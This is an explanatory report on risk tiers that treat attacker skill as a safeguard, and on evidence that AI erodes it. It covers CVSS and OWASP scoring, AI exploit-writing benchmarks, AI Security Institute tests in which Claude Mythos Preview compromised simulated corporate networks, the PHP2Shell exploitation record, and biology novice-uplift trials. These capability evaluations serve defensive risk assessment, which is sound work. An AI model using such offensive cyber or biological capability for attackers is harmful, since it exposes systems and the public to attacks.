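# Risk classification schemes that count attacker skill as a safeguard, and what AI does to them

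## How a risk tier can count difficulty as protection

Governments, standards bodies and companies sort hazards into classes so that the worst get the most attention. A software flaw receives a severity score, a pathogen may go on a control list, and a chemical may be assigned to a treaty schedule. A class is a tier if it carries its own duties, such as a patch deadline, a licence or an inspection. Many schemes put a hazard in a lower tier, or leave it out altogether, because misusing it is thought to take rare expertise. This skill discount treats the shortage of skilled attackers as a safeguard, although nobody maintains or inspects that shortage. AI systems that can explain, plan and in some fields carry out expert work now put the discount in doubt, though how much varies widely by field.

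A risk tier's anchor is the fact it is based on, such as consequence, quantity, exposure or the effort an attacker must make. A skill discount makes attacker effort part of the anchor, whether or not skill appears in the rule's text.

### Why schemes count likelihood at all

Most schemes sort hazards by how much harm they could do and how likely that harm is. Few use the worst outcome alone, because almost everything looks grave if one assumes a capable enough attacker, and there are too few inspectors and engineers to guard against everything. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, the US standards institute's handbook for federal information systems, defines risk as typically a function of harm and likelihood. For hostile acts, assessors estimate likelihood from the adversary's intent, capability and targeting. They estimate how likely someone is to start an attack and how likely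 the attack is to do damage once it has begun, then combine the two.

When an attack requires skill, unskilled attackers fail more often, and many people who expect to fail never try. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) treats these effects separately, as success rate and attempt rate, and judges that AI could realistically raise either in the near term. But it cautions that motivation and organisational capacity still limit who tries, while human skill and operational security still limit who succeeds.

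The discount for difficulty may also reflect a second protection, the ethics people learn while acquiring a skill. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier argues that computers have separated ability from skill, and that long professional training passes on an ethical code along with expertise, which is how he explains the rarity of murderous doctors. The argument rests on plausibility, not data. If it is right, making ability easier to get widens the pool of possible attackers and also raises the share of them who never learned such a code.

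### Four ways skill enters a rating

Some schemes give points for the expertise an attack needs. Security certification bodies calculate an "attack potential" by adding up points for the time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment required. OWASP, a non-profit for software security, has a simpler scheme called the Risk Rating Methodology, in which a tester scores eight likelihood factors from 0 to 9 and averages them. An average below 3 means low likelihood, from 3 up to 6 medium, and 6 or above high. One factor is how easy it is to write or use an exploit, which is code or a procedure that makes use of a vulnerability. A "difficult" exploit scores 3, and one with automated tools available scores 9. The tester scores the access and resources an attacker needs as a separate factor.

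OWASP's worked example averages eight factors to get a likelihood score of 4.375, which is rated medium. If AI tools raised ease of discovery from 3 to 9 and ease of exploit from 6 to 9, the average would rise to 5.5, but the rating would stay medium because the other six factors dilute the change.

OWASP also scores the attackers' skill level, and people have long disagreed about what that score means. On OWASP's archived wiki, a contributor trying to stop an edit war insisted that it measures the skill of the people likely to attack, so a more skilled group means a higher risk. Secure Ideas, a penetration-testing firm, still reads it as the skill an attack requires. On the contributor's reading, a group of novices with a capable AI system keeps the lowest skill score even though the group can now do much more. This happens because the scheme's reference attacker, the one its writers had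 in mind when they rated difficulty, was a person working without such a system.

A scheme can instead lower the score when a certain condition is met. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10, gives a vulnerability a lower score if the attack is complex.

Assumptions about skill are harder to see in a quantity or equipment threshold. A treaty or export rule may impose duties only above a certain tonnage or performance figure. Part of the usual justification is that small amounts and modest equipment pose little danger without a serious programme behind them, with trained staff and a visible scale of work. This assumes a limit on how much expertise a small group can muster, and that assumption may become outdated even if the threshold doesn't change.

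Finally, a scheme can count difficulty as protection by leaving an agent off a list. *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018), a National Academies study for the US Department of Defense, shows the kind of judgement involved. It ranked twelve possible misuses of biotechnology on four factors, one of them "Requirements of Actors", and placed some below the top group partly because the skill required would probably limit them. A ranking can record that reason, but a list shows only whether an agent is included, so a reader cannot tell whether an omitted agent was considered harmless or too hard to misuse.

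### What skill consists of

Skill can be divided into knowledge of facts and instructions, planning and troubleshooting, and hands-on technique. Planning and troubleshooting mean putting steps in a workable order and finding out why one of them failed. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, ask evaluators to divide skill further, with separate measures for information, planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure. An attack on software consists largely of text and commands, so it requires little physical technique, whereas in a laboratory technique may decide the outcome.

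Much of the argument depends on tacit knowledge, know-how that people gain by practice and find hard to pass on in writing. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, described it as "embodied in people rather than words, equations, or diagrams". They concluded that if weapons design stopped and no new generation learned from the old designers, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense become uninvented. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their fuller definition, under which tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". The difference between "has not been" and "cannot be" matters for AI because a language model might well supply know-how that nobody has bothered to write down, but may be unable to supply know-how that no one can put into words.

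Tests of AI models do not always distinguish tacit knowledge that hasn't been written down from tacit knowledge that can't be. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a multiple-choice test with two kinds of question. Answering the tacit-knowledge questions requires tracking down a paper's authors or knowing people in the field, while only people who have tried a protocol know the answers to the troubleshooting questions. Both kinds have answers that fit on a line of text, so the test covers only the tacit knowledge that could be written down, which is still useful to know about.

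In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects to this narrowing. Some tacit knowledge belongs to one person, who may not know they have it. Some exists only in a team and disappears when the team breaks up, and some is part of an organisation's habits. The main evidence is historical. A Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk received extensive protocols and samples for an anthrax weapon, but still needed five years, on-site help from the original designers and long adaptation to local conditions to produce it. This is strong evidence that instructions alone were not enough for an industrial weapons programme. It is weaker evidence about a small group with a more modest aim, and the Stepnogorsk staff had no AI system to consult when something went wrong.

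Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that reliance on tacit knowledge can create a false sense of security, because language models can put the elements of a successful technical project into words. Their evidence includes dialogues in which three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance. A novice may still fail to follow such guidance, but having it removes one of the obstacles that assessors used to count.

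The boundary also moves for reasons other than language models. Revill and Jefferson call tacit knowledge a "somewhat slippery concept" and find that information technology has already eroded parts of it. Video is a likely example. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a laboratory trial in which novices with and without AI access rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. It seems that some techniques that are hard to describe can be taught by demonstration.

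A rating of "difficult" often mixes skill with materials, equipment, access and time. For a nuclear weapon, Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, money, capable institutions and somewhere to build and test, alongside the physicists and chemists. An AI adviser might replace some of the people, but it can't supply the uranium. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, contrast this with biology, where equipment is common, the starting materials occur in nature and skill is one of the main barriers left. A biological risk rating therefore depends far more on a skill discount than a nuclear one does.

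Risk tiers that count time as protection need to separate working time from waiting time. AI can cut working time. A tester at Secure Ideas, for example, reports using it to decode a client's custom protocol in under five hours, a job that would once have taken days. The National Academies committee gave human gene drives, which spread a trait through inheritance, its lowest level of concern because the spread would take generations, and better advice from AI would not shorten that wait.

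Researchers call the contribution of AI to all this uplift: how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the resources they already had. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define harmful uplift as a ratio,

U = (performance of people with AI) / (performance of people without it),

where the people without AI may still use search engines and other ordinary tools. A value of 1 means no change and 5 means a fivefold gain. If nobody succeeds unaided, the ratio is infinite, and they treat that as a warning flag for a new capability. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word as a main label, on the grounds that it presumes an improvement the evidence does not always support.

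The ratio alone is not enough to set a tier. A rise in success from 1 in 100 to 5 in 100 and a rise from 15 in 100 to 75 in 100 both give U = 5, but the hazards are very different. Setting a tier also requires knowing which part of skill the study measured. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans without entering a laboratory. The company notes that the trial does not capture tacit knowledge, laboratory skill, troubleshooting or access to materials. Romero-Severson and colleagues reserve the term "real uplift" for gains in practical laboratory ability.

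### What goes wrong when skill gets cheaper

A hypothetical scheme scores each hazard from 1 to 5 for consequence and for ease of misuse, then multiplies the two scores. Expertise then becomes easy to obtain for only one of the hazards, hazard A.

| Hazard | Consequence | Ease before | Score before | Rank before | Ease after | Score after | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 5 | last | 4 | 20 | first |
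| B | 3 | 4 | 12 | first | 4 | 12 | second |
| C | 2 | 5 | 10 | second | 5 | 10 | last |

Hazard A is no more destructive than before, but more people can now misuse it. An agency that keeps the old scores will rank it wrongly and keep addressing it last. This error is most likely with grave hazards that once looked very hard to misuse, because their scores were discounted the most. These hazards also produce a pattern in which severe hazards are rated unlikely and mild ones likely, which causes trouble even when every rating is current. Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that tables combining frequency and severity can lead to worse-than-random decisions when the two are negatively correlated.

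The required skill may also become easier to obtain by a similar factor for every hazard. Every rating is then too low, but the order stays the same. Suppose three other hazards score 5 (5 × 1), 6 (3 × 2) and 8 (4 × 2), and their ease doubles. The true scores become 10, 12 and 16. Someone who uses the scheme only to decide what to deal with first is unaffected. But if a licence is compulsory from 10 points, all three hazards should now need one, and none does under the old scores. Lowering the cut-off to 5 would fix this without rescoring.

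When raters do keep their scores current, the top tier tends to become crowded. If ease reaches 5 for A, B and C, they score 25, 15 and 10, and all three fall in a top tier that starts at 10. Their scores still differ, only because their consequences differ, but someone who sees only the tier cannot tell them apart. Cox uses the term "range compression" for the general defect of giving very different risks identical ratings. An agency that updates its scores diligently can therefore correct a wrong ranking and still end up with too many risks in the top tier to act on.

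The arithmetic is somewhat suspect because the numbers 1 to 5 give the order of the steps but not the distance between them. A score of 20 therefore does not mean four times the risk of a score of 5. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists calculating with ordinal scales among 24 problems of risk matrices. If each step of ease stood for ten times as many capable people, hazard C would rank first both before and after the change, and A would rise only to second place. A would still overtake B whatever the spacing, because the two end up equally easy and A does more harm.

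### Real information or a perishable fact

One view is that an attack's difficulty is useful evidence about its risk, and that a scheme gets worse if it ignores it. Such a scheme would rank an attack that a few institutes could manage after years of work beside one that anybody could carry out right away. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that people have predicted since the 1980s that each new technique would reduce the skill needed for biological weapons, while actual programmes kept stalling on expertise and on integrating many stages. On this view, worst-case tiers also hinder medicine and industry and fund programmes that protect nobody.

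On the opposing view, difficulty is temporary, but rule-makers have written it into long-lasting rules. Secure Ideas, which sells penetration tests, urges companies to re-examine every risk register entry that was rated lower because of complexity. The firm argues mainly from its own experience and concedes that some barriers still hold, such as keeping a system off any network. TechRadar's *AI tools have made vulnerability exploitation faster and easier* makes the same case against likelihood scores based on the assumption that attackers needed skill and time. Security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), in a statement that Schneier quotes, warn that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years". A treaty schedule or statutory list, by contrast, can take years to amend.

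The two camps are partly talking about different things. Most of the writers who argue that difficulty is a temporary safeguard have software in mind, though Brent and McKelvey apply the argument to biology. The firmest defence of counting difficulty comes from a biodefence scholar's reading of past weapons programmes. Assessors who count difficulty don't claim that it lasts. NIST calls the validity of any risk assessment "bounded in time", and the National Academies committee called its ranking a "snapshot in time". The disagreement is therefore about how much of a given difficulty AI can remove, and whether anyone will revise the rating once that difficulty has gone. The committee made revision easier by publishing a table of the bottlenecks that held back most of the misuses and the developments that would ease them, information that is missing when an item is simply left off a list.

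## What has been measured about AI and the cost of attacker skill

Researchers have tried to measure how much of an attack's difficulty AI removes, using different methods in each field. In software, they usually have a model work alone and record whether it produces a working exploit. This tests how much of the work the model can take over, but most of the results can't be used to calculate the uplift ratio U because they include no people working without AI. In biology, the most informative studies measure how much a model helps a person by comparing novices who have an AI system with novices who have only the internet. Chemistry has far less public evidence than either field.

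### Exploits for flaws that are already public

When a software maker fixes a vulnerability, it usually publishes a notice, and the flaw receives a CVE number, its identifier in a public catalogue. Attackers can read the notice, but they still need an exploit. Organisations that take weeks to install a fix are relying partly on how few people can write an exploit.

Early tests of whether AI could exploit published vulnerabilities were small, and their results varied widely. *FORGE* (2026), which describes a recent exploit-writing system, recounts that agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 (programs that let the model plan and use tools) exploited 87% of 15 vulnerabilities when given descriptions of them. On CVE-Bench, a set of 40 critical flaws in web applications, the best result was 13%. The choice of vulnerabilities probably explains much of that gap, and neither set is large enough to show what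 share of all published flaws a model could exploit.

*From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (September 2025) reported a much larger test, of a system called CVE-GENIE. The system rebuilds the vulnerable program inside a virtual machine, attempts an exploit and confirms success by retrieving a hidden string. According to *FORGE*, it succeeded with 51% of 841 vulnerabilities in 22 programming languages, at $2.77 per vulnerability. If $2.77 is the average over all attempts, each success cost about $5.40, a small fraction of a specialist's hourly cost.

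CVE-GENIE failed to reproduce roughly 410 of the vulnerabilities. In 110 cases it could not set up the program, in 198 it hit a limit on time or cost, and in 52 the virtual machine or the model ran into some other error. Set-up failures are weak evidence that a flaw is hard to exploit. Hitting a limit may be stronger evidence, though CVE-GENIE would presumably have reproduced some of those vulnerabilities with a larger budget.

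Attacks still required some skill in late 2025. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) compared 20 agents on three vulnerabilities, then ran the best three on 80 more. They handled flaws in simple software libraries well but consistently failed when the target was a service with several components and a login. They also did much worse with incomplete information, and their performance depended on how much guidance they had, so some of the skill needed was now in instructing them. The systems tested are at least a year old, and the models of 2026 are much more capable.

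### What Claude Mythos Preview changed

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, saying that its hacking ability made a general release too dangerous. Two months later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. It treats finding a vulnerability separately from developing an exploit for a known one, because an attacker needs both and the evidence for each is different.

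The evidence on exploits is strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit-writing, into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. At the earlier pace, the best models would have reached its level in about November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same spring, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

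The benchmarks in that index set very different standards for success. CyberGym contains 1,507 past vulnerabilities, and a model passes by making the program crash. ExploitGym contains 898 vulnerabilities and requires the model to get its own code to run, but the testers switch off the standard protections. ExploitBench leaves those protections on and uses 41 flaws in V8, an engine that runs JavaScript in web browsers. Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on CyberGym, but that alone would be weak evidence about real attacks. Its large gains on the other two benchmarks are stronger evidence, as is Anthropic's own finding that the model often gained full control over what a program runs, which earlier models rarely did.

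It is less certain that Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded high-severity and critical vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for such searches, and older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The results from curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, support this possibility. Its maintainers had already used several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview found only one low-severity flaw and reported four false positives. Epoch AI concludes that the model's clearer advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious, which still saves experts a good deal of time.

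According to the review, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, two companies with early access, both noted that the model could chain low-severity flaws into a high-severity exploit. A scheme that scores each flaw separately may give every flaw in such a chain a low score, on the assumption that few attackers could combine them.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, tested the model on simulated multi-step attacks and on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden string. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, the model solved 73% of the expert-level challenges and was the first to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, taking over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts.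 The simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring. The tests therefore show that a model can plan and carry out a long attack when nobody is trying to stop it, but not how it would perform against a well-run security team.

A month later the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version completed the corporate-network simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation in 3 of 10. The rise from three to six completions of the corporate-network simulation could be chance, since each version had only ten attempts. The result on the second simulation is harder to dismiss as chance because no model had solved it before.

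The institute has also shortened its estimate of how quickly AI cyber capabilities double. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the estimate was eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months by February 2026. These rates imply growth of about 2.8 and 5.9 times a year, respectively. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend, though the institute could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump. A security rating based on the skill of an AI-assisted attacker in late 2025 would have been well out of date by the following summer.

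Later models have continued to improve. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic announced in June 2026, fully completed 36.7% of runs on CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of end-to-end attacks, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark had scored zero. Because results vary so widely even among leading developers' models, how far AI can make up for an attacker's lack of skill depends on which models the attacker can get.

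Restricting the strongest models gives defenders some time, but perhaps not much. Uren (2026) interprets the Five Eyes agencies' June 2026 warning as a sign that they no longer think powerful offensive capabilities can be kept in benign hands. The reason given in the article's title, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, is progress in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

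People using a model still contribute their own skill. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) drew on the experience of several early users of Mythos and GPT-5.5 and concluded that results may depend less on fully autonomous hacking than on how well people direct the models and check their output. Those users were mostly defenders with expert staff. Their experience shows that experts get more from these models than the models produce alone, but not how far a novice would get, which is what a skill discount depends on.

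### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Benchmarks use preselected vulnerabilities and prepared machines. Two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, provide a test under ordinary conditions. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) recounts that security researchers found several PHP bugs in 2024, which went unfixed because nobody could exploit them. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) also reports that a small team of maintainers knew of the problem. In 2026, a team at the security firm Calif developed working exploits with some help from AI. It is unclear how much the AI contributed.

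Two flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) gives their severity score as 9.2 out of 10. The maintainers applied a skill discount when they put off the repair because exploiting the flaws looked too hard. Within two years, exploiting them was no longer too hard.

The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, spent months getting fixes to the largest web hosts before publishing them on 21 October. Many security specialists, including Whittaker, expected mass break-ins to follow immediately. The best public record of what happened instead comes from the trade press and from companies that watch for attacks using sensors and decoy servers. The company reports include GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), and the press coverage includes Greig's *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*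 (2026) and SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

| Event | Date in October 2026 | Time from publication of the first flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's earliest recorded exploitation attempts | 17 | 4 days before |
| First related activity on GreyNoise's sensors | 21, 08:36 UTC | 5 hours before |
| Publication of the first flaw's CVE entry | 21, 13:48 UTC | 0 |
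| Most of the attacks in a campaign that compromised 24 firewalls | 23 to 24 | 2 to 3 days after |
| Report of 35 successes on one researcher's decoy servers | 26 | 5 days after |
| First success on GreyNoise's sensors | 28, 05:14 UTC | 6 days 15 hours after |

The interval from disclosure to exploitation could therefore be anything from negative, with exploitation coming first, to nearly a week, depending on what counts as exploitation. The successes also need careful interpretation, because the researcher with 35 of them, Adel Karimi of Perplexity, had deliberately chosen a set-up that favoured the attacker. The security companies Sophos and Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 also withdrew early reports that had linked real attacks to the flaws. An average of such intervals across many vulnerabilities would have the same problems unless its compilers used one definition throughout.

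By the evening of 28 October, GreyNoise had recorded 209,276 exploitation attempts and confirmed two successes, both from the same address. That is about one success in 100,000 attempts, although many of the attempts used copied code that could not have worked. Earlier, a day after the fixes came out, Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked.

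This happened even though there were many targets. Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, cites a count of more than 41 million internet-facing PHP services on affected versions on 22 October, against about a million on a fixed one. Most of the public exploits worked only in laboratory conditions and failed on normally configured servers because of address space layout randomisation, a standard protection that moves a program's data to unpredictable places in memory. The early fixes for large hosts also helped. Whittaker credits the secrecy around disclosure and the difficulty of the flaws.

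The security company VulnCheck developed a way past the protection, which its director of exploit development called "far from trivial". SC Media UK reports that another firm, Trail of Bits, had an unreleased exploit that its chief executive said worked on standard production servers. Both teams are specialists. By 26 October the security industry had spent a week "throwing their token budgets at PHP2Shell", according to an analyst at the security company watchTowr, who still saw no reliable, indiscriminate exploitation. Success still depended on skill that week, even though AI was plentiful.

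In the firewall campaign, the attackers who succeeded early were probably already capable people whom AI made faster. The security company Dream, whose findings Greig reports, attributes the campaign to a Chinese group that had written its own exploit for one type of firewall and concentrated on two government-affiliated servers in the United States. This preparation set the group apart from opportunists. Dream also found signs that the attackers had used the AI models DeepSeek and Kimi and had installed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

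By December the trade press was asking whether the alarm over PHP2Shell had been justified or an overreaction (Irei, 2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*). For assigning a risk tier, the more useful finding is that the difficulty of exploiting the flaw delayed mass attacks by at least a week, with millions of servers exposed, but hardly delayed a targeted attack. An organisation that a capable group has reason to attack cannot count on the same delay as a small website.

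### Biology on a screen

The evidence in biology also begins with tests that a model can take alone, such as the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, which consist of expert-written questions about biological knowledge and laboratory problems. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reviews research in which models available by 2025 were already beating human experts on benchmarks for protocol development, troubleshooting and biological knowledge. These scores show that expert information has become easy to obtain, but not whether someone without training can use it.

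*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) comes closer by having novices answer the questions. One group could use several leading models over long sessions, and the control group had only other tools. The ten tasks came from eight benchmarks and were all done on a computer. Novices with AI did better than the control group on seven of the eight benchmarks and better than experts on three of the four that had expert scores. They were also more confident in their answers.

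Yet the models alone often did better than the novices using them. The models supplied the expertise on these tasks, and a novice can make the result worse by asking the wrong question or overruling a correct answer. Measurements of assisted novices may therefore understate the danger when the work can be done entirely on a computer, because a malicious user could let the model do all of it.

Developers also run their own uplift trials, usually before releasing a model. Reflection's planning exercise is typical. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance*, by the research organisation Active Site, found that most public studies with human participants had tested written planning or information retrieval. The few hands-on studies, including one by Anthropic in 2025, had at most ten participants or covered only a short period.

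### Biology at the bench

Active Site's own trial was much larger. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The organisers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These initially included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were added in August. The models ran without the classifiers that developers use to block dangerous requests.

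Participants attempted five tasks that together simulated producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless substitute. They received goals and safety training but no instructions, and had to identify the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from. The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

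Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), against 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). That makes U about 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have made novices much less likely to succeed or more than twice as likely. The organisers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its main result is therefore weak evidence against a moderate effect, though it is better evidence against a very large one.

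The AI group did better on other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was just short of statistically significant. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and significant, but excluding dropouts weakens the protection that random assignment gives. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

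More than half of the novices who had only the internet learned to keep cells alive through repeated transfers, a task that experts thought depended on skills passed on in person. A scheme that discounted a hazard because of that skill would have discounted it too much even before AI models were available. For the full sequence of tasks, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, well above the actual rates. The people whose judgement a risk scheme would normally rely on therefore underestimated novices on one task, overestimated them on the full sequence, and expected far more help from AI than the trial found.

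The trial's age also limits its use. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* warns against treating its result as an estimate of the worst case for frontier AI. It mentions newer biology tools, such as Biomni Lab, that make fewer errors in analysing sequences and writing protocols. Such errors held participants back in the DNA-assembly task, where the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A repeat with the models of late 2026 could easily give a different result for that task, though those models would be less likely to remove the need for manual skill.

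### Why written tests and bench trials disagree

Models beat experts on the question sets but barely helped novices finish laboratory work. These results can both be right, because an expert wrote each benchmark question in technical language and included the relevant facts. A novice at a bench has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out what to ask and recognise a bad answer. The screen-based study suggests that novices lose much of the benefit of a model's knowledge this way, even when the task involves no physical work.

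Practice with AI might reduce the loss, but in the trial, the participants who used the models most did no better at growing cells than those who used them least. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, although the work included judging the health of cells by eye. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it came to think it would have helped them more.

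The difference is also partly arithmetical. Suppose novices complete the three tasks in a sequence with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.35. Their chance of completing all three is 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.35, or about 6.3%. If AI raises the first probability to 0.75, that chance rises to about 7.9%, roughly one more person in a group of 75. These numbers are hypothetical, but the trial was similar, with one task that most people could complete and two that stopped nearly everyone. The score on a question set is an average over separate items, so help with any item raises it. In a sequence, help with an easier task adds little to the completion rate while the harder tasks still stop most people.

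Fast feedback is probably part of why AI has helped more with attacks on software than with laboratory work. An agent can find out in seconds whether an exploit runs, and can try again thousands of times at low cost. CVE-GENIE and the AI Security Institute's simulations both depend on such checks. In a laboratory, cells take days to grow, and a failed attempt may give no clue to its cause. Schemes that cover both fields cannot assume that AI progresses at the same rate in each.

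### Chemistry

There is much less public evidence for chemistry, and the two novice studies tested only biology. The screen-based study makes it plausible that models can also help novices with chemical knowledge and planning, since both are largely text-based. The bench trial is a poorer guide to chemistry because keeping cells alive and handling hazardous chemicals require different skills, fail in different ways and pose different dangers to the person doing them.

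A regulator who wanted a value of U for chemical work would therefore have to extrapolate from another science or rely on expert judgement. Active Site's results were far from the forecasts, which is a reason to be wary of expert judgement. The evidence is too thin to assume either that chemical skill is still as scarce as it was before AI or that AI has made it common.

### Which parts of skill have become cheaper

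The table sorts the parts of skill, along with materials and teamwork, by what the evidence shows in software and in laboratory biology. "Not shown" means that researchers looked and found no clear reduction in cost, but did not rule out a reduction.

| Part of skill | Software | Laboratory biology |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and instructions | Shown to be cheaper | Shown to be cheaper |
| Planning and troubleshooting | Shown to be cheaper on simulated networks without defenders; untested against active defence | Shown to be cheaper for tasks on a computer; not clearly shown at the bench |
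| Carrying out the work | Shown to be cheaper for many published flaws; not shown for reliable attacks across many configurations | Some evidence for growing cells; not shown for a whole sequence |
| Obtaining materials and setting up | Rarely a barrier | Untested |
| Joining the stages into one project | Shown to be cheaper in simulations | Untested |
| Working as a team or organisation | Untested | Untested |

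The untested entries for biology result from the trial's design. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately without having to combine them into one project. This kept the trial safe and made its results easier to interpret. But the trial did not test whether participants could combine the stages, which is the difficulty that delayed past weapons programmes, so it cannot settle the dispute over counting difficulty as a safeguard.

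Participants in the biology trial worked alone, and the software tests had no human team. None of these studies shows whether a model could supply a team's tacit knowledge or do the work of a missing colleague for months.

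## Where CVSS counts attacker effort

AI has made attacker skill easier to obtain, most clearly in software, so a scheme that rates software flaws is a good place to look for scores that are too low because they assume this skill is still scarce. Most published vulnerabilities have a CVSS score. FIRST, a US-based non-profit that supports security incident response teams, maintains the system and sorts scores into four bands: Low (0.1 to 3.9), Medium (4.0 to 6.9), High (7.0 to 8.9) and Critical (9.0 to 10.0).

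FIRST attaches no duties to the bands, but other organisations do, which turns the bands into tiers. In *CVSS is dead to us*, a developer on the security team of curl, the data-transfer library, reports hearing of people whose contracts require them to act on scanner alerts within a set number of business days. Many scanners raise those alerts when a score passes a threshold, so a difference of a point or two can determine whether anyone has to act.

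### Who sets which part of the score

A CVSS score can combine three groups of metrics. Base metrics describe the flaw itself, including how an attacker reaches it, what obstacles the attacker faces and how much damage follows. Threat metrics describe how far attackers have got in exploiting it. Environmental metrics describe the user's set-up, such as a firewall in front of the vulnerable server.

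Under FIRST's current rules, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), the software's maintainer or a third party sets the base metrics, and the organisation that uses the software sets the other two groups. The US National Vulnerability Database states on its website that it assesses only base metrics, so the score a user finds there does not reflect whether an exploit exists.

Attacker effort enters a CVSS score in two places. An analyst, usually at the vendor, judges whether an attack is complex, and that judgement is supposed to be permanent. Each user of the score judges whether anyone has an exploit, and can revise that judgement at any time.

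### A worked score under version 3.1

The older version 3.1 has an explicit formula, which makes the effect of effort easy to see. FIRST calculates one number for how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw and another for the damage:

Exploitability = 8.22 × Attack Vector × Attack Complexity × Privileges Required × User Interaction

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − Confidentiality) × (1 − Integrity) × (1 − Availability)]

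This version of the impact formula applies when the damage stays within the part of the system that has the flaw. The base score is the sum of the two numbers, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place.

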